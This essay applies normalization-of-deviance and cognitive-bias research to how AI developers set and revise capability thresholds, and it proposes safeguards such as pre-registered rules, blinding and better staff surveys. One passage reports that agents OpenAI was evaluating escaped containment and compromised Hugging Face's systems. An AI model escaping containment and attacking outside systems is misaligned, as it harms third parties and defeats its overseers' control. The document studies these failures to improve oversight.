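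A 2019 study of reactions to the weather provides better evidence that people's sense of what is normal can drift. Frances Moore and colleagues analysed more than two billion Twitter posts and found that people posted less about unusual temperatures as those temperatures recurred. People seemed to base their idea of normal on the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier. Yet the mood of their posts suggested that extreme temperatures still made them just as unhappy.

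This may be closer to what happened at NASA than the penny jars are. Foam strikes stopped being a reason to postpone a launch, even though nobody at NASA had decided they were good and engineers spent years drilling vent holes and sanding foam to reduce them.

### When standards become stricter

People's standards can also move in the opposite direction. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues showed participants 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging in colour from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. At first half the dots were blue. The researchers then reduced the share to 6% for some participants, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants about it and paid them to be consistent.

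Levari and colleagues found the same pattern in more important judgments. When threatening faces became rare, participants saw more of the neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they objected to more of the harmless ones. On this evidence, a safety team could become stricter as it sees fewer problems, and eventually raise alarms about trivial ones.

This effect and normalization of deviance may have the same cause, although they seem to contradict each other. If people judge each case partly by comparison with other recent cases, a borderline case looks worse when most of the others are good and better when most are bad. Levari and colleagues also found the reverse effect, in which participants called fewer dots blue as blue dots became more common. Foam loss was extremely common, so by the same principle we would expect NASA's idea of a dangerous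 strike to narrow.

In 2021, Wanyi Lyu and colleagues reported that Levari's effect appeared in the dot task when participants were not told whether their answers were right. When they were told, the effect reversed, and participants became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue when blue dots were rare. People who search for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, tend to miss them for a similar reason. After many correct answers of "nothing there", they expect the next correct answer to be the same.

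Standards are therefore likely to tighten when problems become rare, the definition of a problem is vague, and nobody finds out which alarms were false. They are likely to loosen when problems are common or slowly worsening, or when each decision to carry on appears to turn out well. NASA got that last kind of feedback after almost every flight. It was misleading because a safe landing showed that the foam had not destroyed the shuttle, but not how close it had come to doing so.

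## Whether the shuttle analogy fits rising AI capability scores

AI developers have released a series of more capable models, none of which has yet caused a catastrophe, and they may take the same false comfort from this record that NASA took from safe landings. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are predisposed to drift as NASA did. They believe theirs is the first sustained attempt to apply Vaughan's concept to these companies.

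### The argument that developers are drifting

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from earlier research on organisational failure:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, and people who urge caution end up having to prove their case.
- False assurance from past success treats the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, usually through the ordinary division of labour and without anyone hiding anything.
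- Oversight weakens as regulators come to cooperate with the companies they should be checking.

The paper's premises are that these four mechanisms precede disasters and that AI developers show all of them. Its conclusion is that a developer can complete every test and review and still drift towards disaster, because the mechanisms work through safety procedures.

Three cases support the first premise. Challenger illustrates production pressure and false assurance. At Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, operators had grown used to handling small faults informally, so information about them never reached people with the authority to act. Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. Boeing had expanded the software's role in steps and judged each step acceptable,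 and its own employees did much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee.

### How well the premises hold

All three cases ended in disaster, so they can show how drift happens but not how much the mechanisms raise the risk. Measuring that would require comparing them with organisations that had the same mechanisms but no disaster. If every organisation heading for disaster had all four mechanisms, and so did 80% of the others, finding all four at a developer would multiply the odds of disaster by only 1.25, raising a 10% risk to about 12%.

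Barkett and colleagues accept this limit. They chose the cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases do not show how often the mechanisms end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But the review covered studies that applied Vaughan's concept, so it is not very surprising that those studies found what the concept describes.

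The paper also says that mechanisms that appeared separately in the historical cases appear together at AI companies. The combination may well make the companies more dangerous, but then the three disasters provide no precedent for it.

The second premise is most convincing about production pressure, since some testers have had little time. Despite such pressure, by November 2026 OpenAI had paused some internal training and was holding back its model GPT-6.1 Astra until it could meet its safety standards. These delays are good evidence that OpenAI would not launch just any model, but weaker evidence against drift, because NASA had also postponed launches repeatedly before Challenger.

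Structural secrecy seems weaker at Anthropic than it was at NASA, where a long analysis of the O-rings had shrunk to one chart by the time it reached top management. Anthropic's chief executive receives both the risk assessment and an internal critique of it. In July 2026, though, Anthropic stopped promising to share complete Risk Reports with all its regular-clearance staff and promised to share them with at least 200 employees instead, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. Both reasons are reasonable, but structural secrecy usually develops through ordinary growth and compartmentalization.

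The term "weakened oversight" fits AI less naturally. The FAA handed over work it had the authority to do itself, whereas no US regulator has ever certified AI models the way the FAA certifies aircraft. Some of the checks that do exist have become stronger and others weaker. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

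Barkett and colleagues argue more convincingly that developers write, run and enforce the tests that are supposed to constrain them, which is true whether or not oversight was ever stronger. They concede that AI companies know much more about organisational drift than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, but reply that awareness is not enough if the structure stays the same. They admit that this is hard to verify.

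### What an uneventful deployment proves

The absence of disaster is some evidence of safety, because a safe system is more likely than a dangerous one to avoid disaster, but it is often very weak evidence. The paper goes too far when it calls this inference "logically invalid".

If the chance of losing a shuttle is *p* on every flight, the chance of *n* safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The shuttle flew safely 24 times before the Challenger accident. With *n* = 24, this chance is 5% when *p* is about 12%, so that was the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate. NASA would have needed 299 safe flights in a row to bring the limit below 1%.

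For an AI model, let *s* be the suspicion that it is dangerous, as a probability, and *d* the chance that a dangerous model would have caused a visible disaster by now. If a safe model never causes one, the suspicion after a quiet period should be

*s*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *sd*).

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerous, and suppose a dangerous model would have a 5% chance of causing a visible disaster in six months. Six months without a visible disaster would lower the developer's estimate only to about 19%. In the earlier illustration, clearing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so a developer should clear a model only if it thinks the chance of danger is below 1%. At this rate, the estimate would take more than 31 years to fall that low.

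Suspicion falls much further when *d* is large. If a dangerous model had an 80% chance of revealing itself in the same period and no danger appears, the suspicion falls from 20% to about 5%. Quiet deployment is therefore stronger evidence when many people have a reason to use the dangerous ability, they can succeed quickly, and outsiders would notice.

This helps explain why METR could reasonably give weight to the public record of Claude Opus 4.6 when asking whether anyone had used the model to automate a dangerous field of research. Automating AI research is legal and potentially very profitable, so thousands of capable people had a motive to try, and a company that succeeded would probably have shown signs of it in its products. The argument would be weaker if a company kept both the ability and its results secret.

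The same months without a reported incident are much weaker evidence about weapons, because few people want to cause mass death, a project could take years, and those involved would hide it until they used the weapon. Safeguards weaken the inference further. If filters block dangerous requests, the lack of incidents may show that the filters work, and the model without them could still be well over the threshold.

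Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that when the company judges whether its safeguards are strong enough, it can consider how often related incidents have happened and how severe they were. A low rate of attempted misuse can justify weaker protection. This makes sense for cyberattacks, which are frequent enough to provide useful data. For biological weapons, however, years without an incident may be likely whether or not the safeguards are strong enough.

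### How a high score differs from a damaged seal

NASA's design called for no O-ring erosion, so every eroded ring was a malfunction. A high score on a research task, by contrast, is what an AI developer is trying to achieve. Rising scores are therefore not deviance in themselves, even when they pass a limit the developer set for a test. The deviance would have to be in the developer's response, for instance if it kept judging models to be below a threshold after its tests had stopped supporting that judgment.

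A capability threshold is also only a proxy for danger. NASA's rule against shedding harmful debris described the hazard itself, whereas Anthropic says its AI research threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize". A revised threshold may track the danger better than the original, but the vagueness of what it is meant to capture also makes it easier to find a respectable reason for a convenient revision.

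A developer can reasonably retire a saturated test, but if nobody has a better one, the developer should become less sure that its model is below the threshold. After Opus 4.6 saturated most of the automated tests for AI research, Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of sixteen employees. Dropping the tests was sound, but the survey was too weak to restore the confidence that low scores had once provided.

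Some differences make the AI case worse. The shuttle changed little between flights, so one safe flight was some evidence about the next, while a new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. Barkett and colleagues add that inspectors could measure the depth of a burned O-ring, but equivalent properties of an AI model are much harder to measure.

The shuttle analogy fits incidents better than scores. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had designed them to do this. Normalization would mean coming to treat such escapes as routine, but OpenAI responded with stricter rules. It says it now believes frontier models should be trained without live internet access, and that it monitors every internal deployment where a model uses tools.

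### How developers have changed their thresholds

Developers have also revised the policies that define their thresholds. Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

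Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies did not help much, because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the strongest protections, such as security against the most capable state hackers, looked impossible for one company to achieve alone.

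Anthropic argued that a responsible developer that paused alone could leave AI development to those with the weakest protections, though it acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It still promises to delay a model capable of dramatically accelerating research if Anthropic has a significant lead, or strong evidence that all relevant competitors can show they have contained the risk. In exchange for the weaker commitments, it now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and must seek outside review of some of them.

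Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), called the revised policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He argued that levels fixed in advance had constrained Anthropic, or at least forced it to admit when it broke its word, whereas a company that only has to convince itself with a "strong argument" can always do so if the launch matters enough. He also objected that the policy required nothing to happen before a release and no longer covered cyber operations.

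He is right about the loss of outside constraint. But Anthropic's reasons have merit, because a promise that no company can keep alone would eventually have had to change. Anthropic says it considered defining the next safeguards so that they were easy to meet, which would have nominally kept the promise, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

OpenAI's main revision, in April 2025, reduced the framework's four risk levels to two, High and Critical. OpenAI said this made the levels clearer and tied each to specific commitments. The revision also moved persuasion out of the framework and into OpenAI's rules for how models behave and how people may use them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions, and possibly a critical-risk model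 if a rival had already released a similar one. The earlier limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the two policies differ less than this comparison suggests.

The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the new version was not much of a commitment. It described the thresholds as moderately worrying, especially the one for cyberattacks, the only category that triggered safeguards against a model acting on its own goals. OpenAI had also not yet worked out what it would do about models at the Critical level.

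That gap became urgent on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to that conclusion only the night before. Later that month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI also planned to apply safeguards earlier in development. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release.

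Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. In September 2025 it introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) said in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had also sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. In April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels", meant to catch less extreme risks sooner, and recommended stronger security for models that people could misuse.

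In the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI welcomes both April changes but finds some of the new levels vague, and complains that the framework does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

One of Google DeepMind's rules is uncomfortably close to NASA's practice. The company sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels. It may update a threshold that a model has reached if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This is sensible if the threshold was set too low, but doing it every time a model reaches a threshold, without learning anything new about the danger, would be normalization of deviance. The framework also lets the company adjust alert thresholds when fast progress has made its safety margin too small.

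| Date | Revision | Effect on the standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds an AI research threshold, but turns its threshold for autonomous replication into a prompt for more testing | Mixed |
| April 2025 | OpenAI moves to two levels and removes persuasion | Mostly looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes all sophisticated insiders from the thieves its ASL-3 security must stop | Looser |
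| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds manipulation and reviews of large internal deployments | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unconditional commitment to pause and adds Risk Reports | Looser on action, tighter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind adds earlier warning levels and more security | Tighter |
| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its AI research threshold | Looser |

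Barkett and colleagues suggest using such revisions to tell whether developers are learning or normalizing deviance. The revisions should follow new safety information if developers are learning, and competitive events if they are normalizing. Under normalization, the language should also become more permissive and clauses about competitors more entrenched.

The record is mixed on the first two points, but all three developers now let competitors influence their standards. Google DeepMind can judge that its own model adds little risk if similar models with few protections are already public. That may be true of any one release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the baseline for the rest. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a Risk Report in which such reasoning plays a major role.

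Timing is harder to interpret than the paper suggests, because a new model can be both a competitive event and a source of safety information. Anthropic excluded insiders in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 protections. It narrowed its AI research threshold in July 2026, when its estimates of acceleration were approaching the limit. Under the revised threshold, a constant or slowing pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Motivated reasoning could explain this timing, but people also tend to notice a rule's flaws when they first have to apply it.

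### Four conditions for normalization, and the Claude record

A change in an organisation's practice deserves to be called normalization of deviance if it meets four conditions:

1. The organisation had stated a standard.
2. It departed from that standard repeatedly.
3. It had no new evidence about the risk that justified the departures.
4. Each departure became the baseline for the next decision.

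NASA's treatment of foam meets all four conditions. The third distinguishes normalization from learning, and an uneventful record is not useful new evidence when *d* is small. The fourth distinguishes normalization from a series of exceptions that leave the rule intact.

Anthropic's testing schedule is a small, partial example. Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished its evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its first policy. The next version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality testing, which is plausible. The new rule accommodated a departure from a stated standard, but the departure happened once rather than repeatedly.

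The scores above the limits for AI research look like a better candidate for the analogy, but launching after a high score was not in itself a departure from the standard. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both exceeded several of the limits, and Anthropic then stopped relying on the tests. Anthropic had said only that a score above such a limit would need a closer look, and it did look more closely, although its surveys were poor evidence.

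The case for the shuttle analogy is strongest for the verdicts. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a capability threshold. Anthropic ruled that Opus 4.5 was below the AI research threshold while warning that, with highly effective scaffolding, models were plausibly not very far from it. It then ruled that Opus 4.6 was also below the threshold while admitting that it did not know how far below. Two weeks after publishing its explanation of the second verdict, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that gives little advance detail about which tests determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

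| Condition | AI research verdicts on Opus 4.5 and 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Stated standard | Met: a case that the model is "sufficiently far" from the threshold |
| Repeated departure | Arguably met, twice, depending on what "sufficiently" means |
| No new evidence | Partly met: there were new surveys and tests, but they were weak |
| New baseline | Largely met: judgment replaced fixed limits, and the next policy accepted this |

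This comes close to normalization of deviance. Anthropic relaxed its standard for deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold, but it kept most of the protection that depended on that decision, which NASA did not do when it waived its launch constraint. Anthropic kept the security that a crossing would have required and promised a written argument about sabotage for every clearly more capable model.

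Anthropic had no such substitute for weapons. Crossing CBRN-4 would have required stronger safeguards that it had not yet specified, and it cleared both models with less confidence than it wanted. The uplift trials provided new evidence about each model, so the third condition was not met then. That condition would come much closer to being met if Anthropic regularly cleared models as capable as their predecessors without new trials, as it did with Claude Opus 5.

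Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold also counts against a general drift. NASA made no equivalent finding about foam before it lost Columbia. The announcement shows that the threshold could still be met after several revisions, but it does not show that Anthropic would have recognised a crossing of the original threshold in time.

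## Safeguards in how the judgment is made

A developer can guard against all three biases without knowing which is at work. It can change what assessors decide in advance, what they see and when, and which questions they must answer before reaching a verdict.

Telling people to be careful does very little. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) describes earlier experiments in which researchers warned participants about anchoring and even told them which way it would pull their estimates. Neither the warnings nor a prize for the best estimate reduced the effect. Procedures that change the task itself look more promising.

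### Decision rules written before the scores

Before testing starts, a developer can write down which results will lead to which verdict. These rules should also specify details that people could otherwise decide after seeing a score, such as how many attempts the model gets and which runs count as faulty. This mainly helps against motivated reasoning, because nobody can pick a standard to suit the result. Dating the rules also makes normalization of deviance easier to spot, since anyone can compare each limit with the one before.

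In a 2005 experiment, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to choose a police chief. Participants tended to treat whichever qualifications the male candidate had as the important ones. The preference for the man disappeared when participants had to commit to their criteria before learning the candidates' sex.

In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Only 2 of the 25 later trials did, after researchers had started to register their main outcome in advance. Standard treatments and other things also changed over the same period, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

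Anthropic already uses such rules in some cases. Before its creative biology trial of Claude Opus 4.6, it registered that it would require a significant difference between the groups and at least some participants who fully succeeded. People with the model scored about twice as high as those without it, but none fully succeeded. The rule may be too lenient, but Anthropic did not make it up afterward to explain away the higher scores.

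Thresholds for judging capability can change, as happened with a virology trial in which experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus and graders counted critical failures out of 18. Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 as an important signal of growing capability. In February 2026, after consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 because it thought this better reflected the difficulty of carrying out a protocol in a laboratory. Participants with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which met neither threshold. Two months later, Anthropic reported an average of 4.3 for Claude Mythos Preview, which would have met the old threshold but was well above the new one.

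February was a good time to change the mark, because doing so did not affect the verdict on the model under review. But Anthropic could already see that its models were approaching the old mark. A simple precaution would be to report the next model's result against both marks and explain any difference in the verdict.

The analysis needs rules as well, because Anthropic's measure of acceleration depends on where it splits its models' capability scores into an earlier and a later period. Anthropic tried three splits for Mythos Preview and found that the later rate of progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one. The threshold concerned a doubling, which falls within that range. Anthropic reported the whole range, which prevents anyone from quietly choosing the convenient figure. Fixing the split before calculating the ratio would have been better still.

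A rule that covers only low scores no longer applies once a model saturates the tests. When Opus 4.6 saturated most of the AI research tests, Anthropic fell back on a staff survey for which it had set no limit. It broadly expected a model past the threshold to receive "many affirmative responses" across most or all research areas, which leaves unclear whether five of sixteen counts as many.

A developer can specify in advance that if a test saturates, the team must either run a particular harder test or treat the model as over the threshold. This gives the developer a reason to build the harder test early.

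Rules can also rest on expert judgment, which saturates less easily. Anthropic had more than a dozen experts rate, from 0 to 4, how much help Mythos Preview gave them. Anthropic would have considered the model plausibly capable of helping with novel weapons if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had given it a 4. None did, and the median rating was 2.

A rule written in ignorance can be bad, so decision-makers need some way to depart from it. They could be free to be stricter than the rule, but have to publish their reasons before clearing a model that does not meet it.

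### Hiding the last verdict and the launch date

Assessors do not need to know the launch date to judge what a model can do, and hiding it removes one reason to hope for a particular answer. They can also do most of their work without knowing the verdict on the previous model, and hiding that verdict reduces anchoring.

The best-known demonstration of the problem is a 2006 study of fingerprint examiners by Itiel Dror and two colleagues. They gave five experienced examiners a pair of prints each, told them that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and asked them to ignore this background. In fact, each examiner had judged that pair to be a match in a real case years earlier. Only one still called it a match. Three said the prints came from different people, and one could not decide.

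Five examiners is a tiny sample, and some might have changed their minds without the misleading story. In a follow-up by Dror and David Charlton, six examiners reversed 4 of 24 earlier decisions when given misleading information and 2 of 24 without it. A difference that small could easily be chance. The reversals without misleading information also show that experts are inconsistent even when nobody is trying to influence them.

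*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports a more recent experiment, in which participants thought a face looked more like the culprit's if they believed that the software had found a close similarity, although the researchers had assigned the similarity scores at random. Similarly, an assessor who learns, before reading a model's transcripts, that the model ranks below its predecessor on a capability index may interpret them differently.

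*How Much Information is Too Much* (2019), from CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, describes a case manager model for forensic laboratories, in which one person knows the whole case and gives each examiner only what the examiner's task requires. An AI developer could appoint an evaluation manager who knows the model's name, its predecessor's verdict and the launch date, but gives assessors a file under a code name. If blinding every assessor is too expensive, the developer could use another method CSAFE describes and have a second assessor repeat the most important judgments without the biasing information.

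Graders are easier to blind than people who use the model. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes evidence line-ups, in which an examiner has to find the true match among decoys. A developer could similarly give graders an unlabeled mix of plans by people who used the new model, an older model or only the internet.

The statisticians can also work blind. In 2015 Robert MacCoun and Saul Perlmutter urged other sciences to adopt a practice from physics, in which software hides the real results by adding a secret number to the data or shuffling the labels until the analysts have settled on their method. Anthropic's analysts could use this practice to choose where to split their trend line before they know whether the ratio is above or below 2.

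### Releasing information in a fixed order

Some information is both useful and biasing. For example, the previous model's test results are relevant evidence, but an evaluator could guess from them what verdict that model received. Forensic scientists handle such information with a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner studies the print from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may revise the analysis afterwards, within limits, but must document every change.

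A linear approach prevents examiners from starting with the suspect and then finding matching features in the evidence. According to *Biased and Biasing*, such circular reasoning contributed to the FBI's Madrid error, and the FBI laboratory adopted a more linear approach partly in response.

*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the idea to expert decisions in general, because people can reach different decisions when they see the same information in a different order. In LSU-E, experts always begin with the evidence itself. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives criteria for ordering the information, with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant items first.

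A capability determination could run like this:

1. Assessors read the threshold and the decision rule.
2. They study the new model's scores and transcripts under a code name, and each writes down a probability that it is over the threshold.
3. They receive earlier models' results on the same tests, along with staff impressions of the new model, and revise their figures.
4. The evaluation manager reveals the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them, and assessors revise once more.
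5. The decision-makers receive all the figures, with a written reason for each change.

Suppose an assessor writes down an estimate of 12%, lowers it to 10% after seeing the earlier models' results, and lowers it again to 2% after learning that Anthropic cleared those models. If the assessor already had all the evidence behind Anthropic's decisions, the last drop is probably anchoring. Without the written figures, neither the assessor nor anyone else would notice it.

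The record does not prove that bias caused a change, and it cannot undo one. Researchers have shown many times that irrelevant information can sway experts, but there is much less research on whether unmasking makes their verdicts more accurate. The procedure has also been slow to enter practice. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) presents a worksheet for laboratories, which previously had little concrete guidance on using the expanded method.

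### Considering the opposite

Once assessors have seen the evidence, they can look for reasons why their first impression might be wrong. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested whether this reduces bias in how people read studies on a social issue and in the questions they ask about someone's personality. In both experiments, which had 150 participants in total, considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

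In the experiment on social issues, participants had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The same question applies to model testing. A team that wants to discard an alarming score because of a software fault can ask whether it would have looked for the fault if the score had been reassuring.

The technique can also reduce anchoring. In the first of their two studies, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 mechanics and car dealers and asked what it was worth. The experimenter first suggested either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks. Experts who heard the higher figure gave estimates 1,043 marks higher, on average, than those who heard the lower one. Other experts had to give arguments against the suggested price before making their own estimate, and among them the gap was 347 marks, a third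 as large.

This is encouraging, because the experts had the car in front of them and believed they were dealing with a real customer. But each group had only 15 people, and some of the anchoring effect apparently remained. The experts also found it harder to think of arguments against the lower figure, which was close to what a dealer would pay. "The last model was below the threshold" is also a plausible starting point, so assessors may struggle to argue against it.

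In the second study, 31 students saw a high or low number that they believed was random and were asked for the probability of political events. Some then listed three arguments for the event, and others listed three against it. Estimates moved in the direction of the arguments, whichever number the students had seen, and the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor estimates did not shrink significantly. Listing arguments therefore seems to correct an anchor only when the arguments push the other way.

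Assessors who start from "below the threshold" should therefore list reasons why the new model might be above it. If their starting point was right, this may lead them to overestimate the model's capabilities. That error is tolerable when clearing a dangerous model would be far worse than a false alarm.

A short list of opposing reasons is probably best. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found that asking people for ten reasons why an event could have turned out differently made them more confident that its outcome had been inevitable. People who struggle to think of ten may conclude that there are few good ones.

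### Imagining failure and inviting dissent

The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and each member writes down why. For a capability determination, the team could imagine that a year has passed and the model they cleared has turned out to be over the threshold. Someone who would hesitate to say "I think we are wrong" can then give a reason without opposing the launch. The exercise may also help against normalization of deviance, because the team has to explain how problems could arise after a period without any.

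The evidence that premortems improve decisions is weak. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave longer and more specific explanations for an event when they treated it as certain. Setting the event in the past made little difference. In 2010 Elizabeth Veinott and colleagues had 178 students evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other techniques did, such as listing its weaknesses, but lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident.

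Another option is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue that the model is dangerous. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared sincere dissenters with people playing devil's advocate in three different ways. The sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking than any of the role-players. In a related study from the same year, listeners responded to an assigned advocate partly by thinking of more arguments for the view they already held.

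These were laboratory discussions, and the researchers measured the thinking that dissent provoked, not whether groups reached the right answer. An earlier meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk found that assigned devil's advocates improved decisions compared with a single expert's recommendation, so having one is probably better than having none. But if someone on the team really believes that the model has crossed the threshold, that person should present the case before the others commit to a view.

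### Fresh assessments against a fixed baseline

A developer could also set aside its earlier verdicts at regular intervals and assess its best model from scratch. The team would run the full set of trials and compare the results with a fixed baseline, such as what people can do without AI. This mainly addresses anchoring and normalization of deviance, which both depend on using the last case as the standard for the next.

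In the earlier example with invented numbers, anchoring made a developer two models late in recognising a crossing. A fresh assessment of the third model would have caught the crossing at once, and a fresh assessment of the fourth would have caught it one model late. The interval between fresh assessments therefore limits how long the error can last.

Anthropic follows part of this approach. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured help with weapons against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023.

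A fixed baseline is of limited use if the test conditions change. In Anthropic's virology trial, participants given two days with Claude Opus 4 averaged 8.4 critical failures, those given four days with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, and those given three days with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The groups with more days did better, and Anthropic acknowledged that the schedule might explain some of the differences. It later reported that participants in the Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 trials had the same 16 working hours, which makes the number of days less of a concern, but a decline from one model to the next is still hard to interpret. Giving a few participants in every trial an old model would show how much the conditions mattered.

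The case for periodic reassessment rests mostly on this kind of reasoning and on failures such as the metal hip implant. Experiments on single judgments provide little evidence about whether an organisation that starts afresh every six months makes fewer mistakes. If the same people do the reassessment, they may also remember their earlier answer, and the new assessment would then not be independent of it.

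### Writing down the burden of proof

On the night before Challenger's launch, the burden of proof shifted without Thiokol's head of engineering noticing. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model counts as over the threshold unless the team shows otherwise. A developer can make a similar shift harder by writing this default at the top of the assessment form. The form should also state that the default applies when time runs out or a test proves faulty. This helps against motivated reasoning, because ambiguous evidence no longer favours launching the model.

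The standard should be expressed as a number. In 1985 Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton gave mock jurors different standards of proof. Stricter standards led to fewer verdicts for the side with the burden of proof when they were expressed as probabilities, but not when they were explained in the usual legal language. These were simulated trials, but the finding suggests that assessors may treat "sufficiently far from the threshold" and "probably below it" as much the same. "Less than a 1% chance of being above it" is harder to misread, even if nobody can estimate the chance precisely.

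The form should also specify what counts as proof, as the Mythos Preview determination shows. Anthropic planned to use its capability index to rule out AI-driven acceleration if progress had not sped up, and to investigate further if it had. Progress had sped up, so Anthropic interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said they had made them without significant help from AI. These researchers know best how they did the work, and outside reviewers received further details. But researchers may also prefer to credit their own work over AI's, and Anthropic could not publish the details. The conclusion would be easier to trust if Anthropic had decided beforehand how much weight to give such interviews.

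### Redesigning the staff survey

The survey that Anthropic used to clear Opus 4.6 had leading wording and coarse answer options, and Anthropic followed up only on the alarming answers. All three problems would take fairly little effort to fix.

The first safeguard is more neutral survey wording, which METR recommended. The title could be "Survey of research capabilities", and the main question could be "What is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that this model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher in your area, given three months of work on scaffolding and tools?" The survey should define the whole job, including the weeks of ambiguous work, because Anthropic found that some respondents had an easier threshold in mind.

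Asking for a probability matters most. METR suggested either an option for "very unlikely", below 1%, or a free choice of percentage. The original survey would have given the same result for each of these three imaginary groups:

| Private estimates of sixteen staff | Result with "under 50%" as the lowest option | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1% | 0 of 16 | 1% | 1% |
| Twelve at 1%, four at 49% | 0 of 16 | 13% | 1% |
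| All 40% | 0 of 16 | 40% | 40% |

A developer with a cut-off of 1% might narrowly clear the first model, but it should not clear the third. The mean is a better summary here than the median, as the second group shows. Four people who have seen the model do something remarkable may know something that the other twelve do not, and the median does not reflect their views.

Survey responses should be private. In Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, participants went along with a mistaken majority much less often when they could write their answers privately. Someone outside the assessment team could collect the responses and pass on the figures and comments without names.

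Follow-up should treat high and low answers alike. Suppose that four of sixteen people would say "yes" if they fully understood the question, and that each person has a 25% chance of misunderstanding it and giving the wrong answer. On average, the first round produces six "yes" answers, three of them mistaken. If the developer contacts only those six people and corrects every mistake, it counts three "yes" answers. If it contacts everyone, it also finds the person who wrongly said "no" and reaches the correct total of four. When people can answer with any percentage, the interviewer should ask everyone the same questions without knowing their answers, and the developer should publish the figures from before and after the follow-up.

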